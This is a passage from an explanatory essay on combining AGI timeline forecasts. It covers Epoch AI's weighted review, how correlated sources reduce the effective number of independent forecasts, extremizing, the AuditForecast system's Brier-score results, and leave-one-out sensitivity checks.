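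### Epoch AI's weights

Epoch AI used both methods in its review, which mostly covers forecasts from 2022 and earlier. It asked its staff how likely each model's assumptions were to be essentially accurate and how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated on this question, then averaged the answers. The review's dates are now badly outdated, but few other published reviews show their weights so openly.

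| Forecast | Type | Weight within its type | AGI or transformative AI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological comparisons | Model | 0.50 | 47% |
| Davidson's prior from failed attempts | Model | 0.28 | 11% |
| Past shifts to faster economic growth | Model | 0.16 | 8% |
| Rate of major discoveries in AI | Model | 0.03 | 8% |
| Simulating a whole human brain | Model | 0.03 | 25% |
| Samotsvety's forecasters | Judgement | 0.40 | 60% |
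| Metaculus | Judgement | 0.23 | 63% |
| Cotra's personal forecast | Judgement | 0.17 | 60% |
| Holden Karnofsky's personal forecast | Judgement | 0.12 | 44% |
| AI Impacts' 2022 survey | Judgement | 0.08 | 40% |

Epoch AI got a median of 2089 by pooling the models linearly and 2045 by pooling the judgements logarithmically. The 44-year gap comes mainly from models that use only long-run historical rates. Three of the five models had medians after 2100, and one had a median after 3000.

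Epoch AI's staff disagreed a lot about the weights. One person gave Cotra's model 0.83 and Davidson's 0.08, while another gave them 0.42 and 0.50. Across the five models, the first person's weights give 41% by 2050 and the second's give 26%. Epoch AI warned that its pooled dates were sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the pooling method, so readers should take them "with a large pinch of salt".

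Averaging 2089 and 2045 into a single date would be a mistake because the judgements draw partly on the models. Cotra's model has half the weight among the models, and Cotra's personal forecast, which came from an updated version of that model, has 17% of the weight among the judgements. Karnofsky also drew on several of the models. Epoch AI kept the two groups separate, describing the models as roughly a way to form a prior and the judgements as roughly a way to form a conclusion.

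### How many sources there really are

Pooling reduces error because mistakes in different directions partly cancel. Shared mistakes don't. Suppose each source's date for AGI has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two sources have a correlation of ρ. The average of n sources then has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

An average of m independent sources would have a variance of σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent sources, by the same formula as for forecasting questions with correlated errors:

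m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Five sources with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent sources. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* credits this way of counting to Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985).

| Correlation | 2 sources | 5 sources | 10 sources | Unlimited sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | No limit |
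| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

The last column is 1/ρ, the maximum number of independent sources that any number of correlated sources can be worth. If each source is typically wrong by ten years, five independent sources would reduce the error to 4.5 years, but five with a correlation of 0.6 would reduce it only to 8.2. Large surveys have the same problem. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey of AI authors would be worth just under ten independent people.

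*On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) studies how the benefit of adding respondents shrinks in a long-running American survey of economic forecasters. Researchers can compare years of those forecasts with what happened, but nobody can do that for AGI, so the 0.6 is a guess and it makes sense to try several values.

A more drastic response to not knowing the correlation is to choose the strategy with the best guaranteed result under the worst possible correlation. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) shows that when there are two states of the world and two actions, that strategy is to use one source and ignore the others. An official who only has to decide whether to start preparing for AGI by 2030 is close to that situation. But guarding against the worst case is very cautious, and with more complicated decisions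 the best strategy can use several sources. The result is therefore a better reason to ask which single source one would keep than to discard the others.

### Extremizing

Extremizing means pushing a pooled forecast away from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one. In some cases this is right, though it can sound like a way to create unfounded confidence. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives an example. Somebody picks a coin at random from a basket with one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see a flip land heads, and each correctly reports a 2/3 chance that the coin is two-headed.

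If both forecasters saw the same flip, the combined estimate is still 2/3. If they saw different flips, it is 4/5, because each head doubles the odds. Averaging 2/3 and 2/3 can't produce 4/5, but squaring the odds of 2 to 1 gives 4 to 1, which is a probability of 4/5. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so the right amount of extremizing depends on whether the forecasters share information.

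Satopää and colleagues generalise this to n forecasters who each have a share δ of all the relevant information. Any two of them have a fraction λ of their information in common, and together they have a share δ′. The amount by which the average needs stretching varies from case to case, but it is centred on

n / (1 + (n − 1)λ) × √((1 − δ) / (1 − δ′)).

The first part is again the effective number of sources, with shared information in place of correlated errors. The stretching applies to a transformed scale on which 50% is zero and which behaves much like the logarithm of the odds. For two forecasters who each have 30% of the information, the formula gives a stretching factor of 2.6 if they share none of it, 1.4 if they share 60%, and 1, meaning no extremizing, if they share all of it. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) likewise advises little extremizing for forecasts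 from a team that works closely together and a lot for forecasts from widely different sources.

People who forecast AGI look more like the close team. They read the same METR graph, the same system cards and often each other's work, so they have little separate information for extremizing to recover.

The usual method can also move the estimate in the wrong direction. Satopää and colleagues assume even odds before any information arrives, but the forecaster in the example started at 20%. The evidence on balance makes AGI by 2030 more likely, since it raises the pooled estimate to 26%. Raising the pooled odds to the power 1.5 lowers the estimate to 18%, below the starting point, while applying the same power to the movement away from 20% raises it to 30%. When two versions of a correction move the estimate in opposite directions, and the sources overlap this much, it is better to keep the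 pooled estimate unchanged.

### Checking for overlap

AuditForecast, a recent AI forecasting system, follows nearly the same steps as the worked example. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) describe it in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, where they observe that AI forecasters tend to collect news, discuss it in prose and then attach a probability with no visible calculation. AuditForecast instead makes the AI first choose a quantitative model and calculate a base probability. The AI then lists other factors and puts each through two checks. The scope check removes anything the base probability already includes, and the independence check merges or drops factors with the same underlying cause. Each remaining factor gets a likelihood ratio, and the program multiplies them.

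Cao and colleagues tested the system on questions that resolved in April and May 2026. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better, for OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

| Method | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Market price at the time | 0.149 | 0.106 |
| GPT-5.4 searching and reasoning freely | 0.134 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5.4 with AuditForecast | 0.123 | 0.087 |

Two weaker models also improved with the system, but on Kalshi they still did worse than the market price. Cao and colleagues also tested the system with one part removed at a time. Removing either check worsened the score from 0.076 to 0.082, and having the AI combine the factors in prose worsened it to about the same level. This is direct evidence that double counting makes forecasts worse, though it comes from only 37 events and the differences are small.

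After the outcomes were known, Cao and colleagues had another AI review the AI forecaster's factors for questions about share prices. The reviewer judged that 73% pointed in the right direction and 66% were about the right size. The forecaster overstated factors much more often than it understated them. If people also tend to overstate factors, they should shrink their likelihood ratios towards 1. Taking the square root of each ratio in the worked example cuts the result from 37.5% to 28%.

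Most of the accuracy came from the base probability. On questions about whether a price would cross some threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.098, and the extra factors improved it only to 0.094. Forecasters can calculate a base probability for a share price from decades of daily movements, but for AGI they have only priors like Davidson's, so a careful list of likelihood ratios can't make an AGI forecast nearly as reliable.

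Sarma and colleagues rate six signals by how consistent and independent they are, but don't combine them into a number. The table below adds a last column to theirs, showing where each signal would enter the calculation.

| Signal | Robustness | Place in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | Raw evidence |
| Capital investment | High | Raw evidence, overlapping with company predictions |
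| Forecasts moving to earlier dates | High | Already in the current surveys and prices |
| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | Raw evidence |
| Specific predicted dates | Low | Pool them, don't multiply |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Usually a different milestone |

A high rating doesn't mean a large likelihood ratio. Sarma and colleagues explicitly rate robustness, not accuracy about dates. Growth in computing power is easy to measure, but if people who expect AGI in 2030 and people who expect it in 2050 all predicted the growth that occurred, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it shouldn't change anyone's forecast. A noisy measurement that the two groups predicted differently is more useful evidence.

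They also warn that evidence from companies can be circular. The firms that invest the most are often the ones that predict AGI soonest, so their spending and predictions reinforce each other and don't count as two confirmations. The pair would fail AuditForecast's independence check.

### The case against a single number

The pooled 26% looks more exact than it is. Leaving out each source in turn is a quick way to see how much the estimate depends on it.

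| Left out | Own estimate | Pooled estimate (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.5% | 26% |
| Releases, with the papers' 1.5 put back | 31% | 24% |
| Policy | 33% | 25% |
| Market | 37.5% | 25% |
| Survey | 37.5% | 34% |
| Own estimate | None | 22% |

The range is 22% to 34%, and the survey matters most. The forecaster should therefore examine the survey most closely, starting with when people answered it. If they answered before the release with a ratio of 2, the forecaster can update the survey's estimate to account for that release. This raises the survey's estimate from 15% to 26% and the pooled estimate to 31%. Updating the market's estimate in the same way would count the release twice, because traders had already seen it.

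The table keeps the prior at 20% throughout, and an error shared by all the sources would not show up in any row.

Sarma and colleagues object to averaging itself. They suggest that decision-makers try to understand the competing views of technological change behind the forecasts, instead of treating each forecast as a data point. One group expects bigger versions of current systems to reach AGI by the early 2030s. A second thinks AGI needs new ideas and expects it between the 2030s and the 2050s or later. A third may accept early dates for the technology but expects the economy to change slowly. Combining the first group's forecasts with those of the most sceptical members of the second, who expect AGI in the 2050s or later, could easily give a median around 2040, which neither side thinks likely.

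Even when an average is right, it can hide how much the views behind it disagree. A forecaster could reach a 26% chance of AGI by 2030 because every plausible view gives about 26%. Or they could give a 40% chance to a view on which AGI by 2030 is 55% likely, and a 60% chance to a view on which it is 7% likely, since 0.4 × 55% + 0.6 × 7% ≈ 26%. In the second case, the forecaster should expect the estimate to move a long way as it becomes clear which view is right. That gives a planner more reason to wait for evidence and to avoid plans that are hard to reverse.

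Still, a forecaster who offers only scenarios can never be shown to be wrong. Governments and companies have to decide how much to spend on preparing, and those decisions depend on probabilities even if nobody writes them down. So it is better to publish the single estimate with the scenarios and the leave-one-out range than to withhold it.

The forecaster should also say in advance what would change the estimate. Suppose METR is about to publish a study of a second company, similar to its study of Anthropic. The forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the study will find doubled progress if AGI arrives by 2030, and a 43% chance if it doesn't. A finding of doubled progress then has a ratio of 0.60 / 0.43 = 1.4 and would raise the estimate from 26% to 33%. Any other finding has a ratio of 0.40 / 0.57 = 0.7 and would lower it to 20%.

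Writing down the new estimate for each outcome is a useful test of honesty, because the two estimates, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must average to the present one. Here they do (0.47 × 33% + 0.53 × 20% = 26%). If every result a forecaster can imagine would move them to an earlier date, their forecast should already have an earlier date.

Sarma and colleagues advise against attaching automatic responses to such results. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that were meant to last for years, and no single such result changed policy much. It is hard to predict which result will matter, and people argue about its significance when it comes. Their warning is fair for policy, but a forecast is much easier to revise than a law. Forecasters who commit to a ratio before the result appears also can't decide afterwards that they had expected it.
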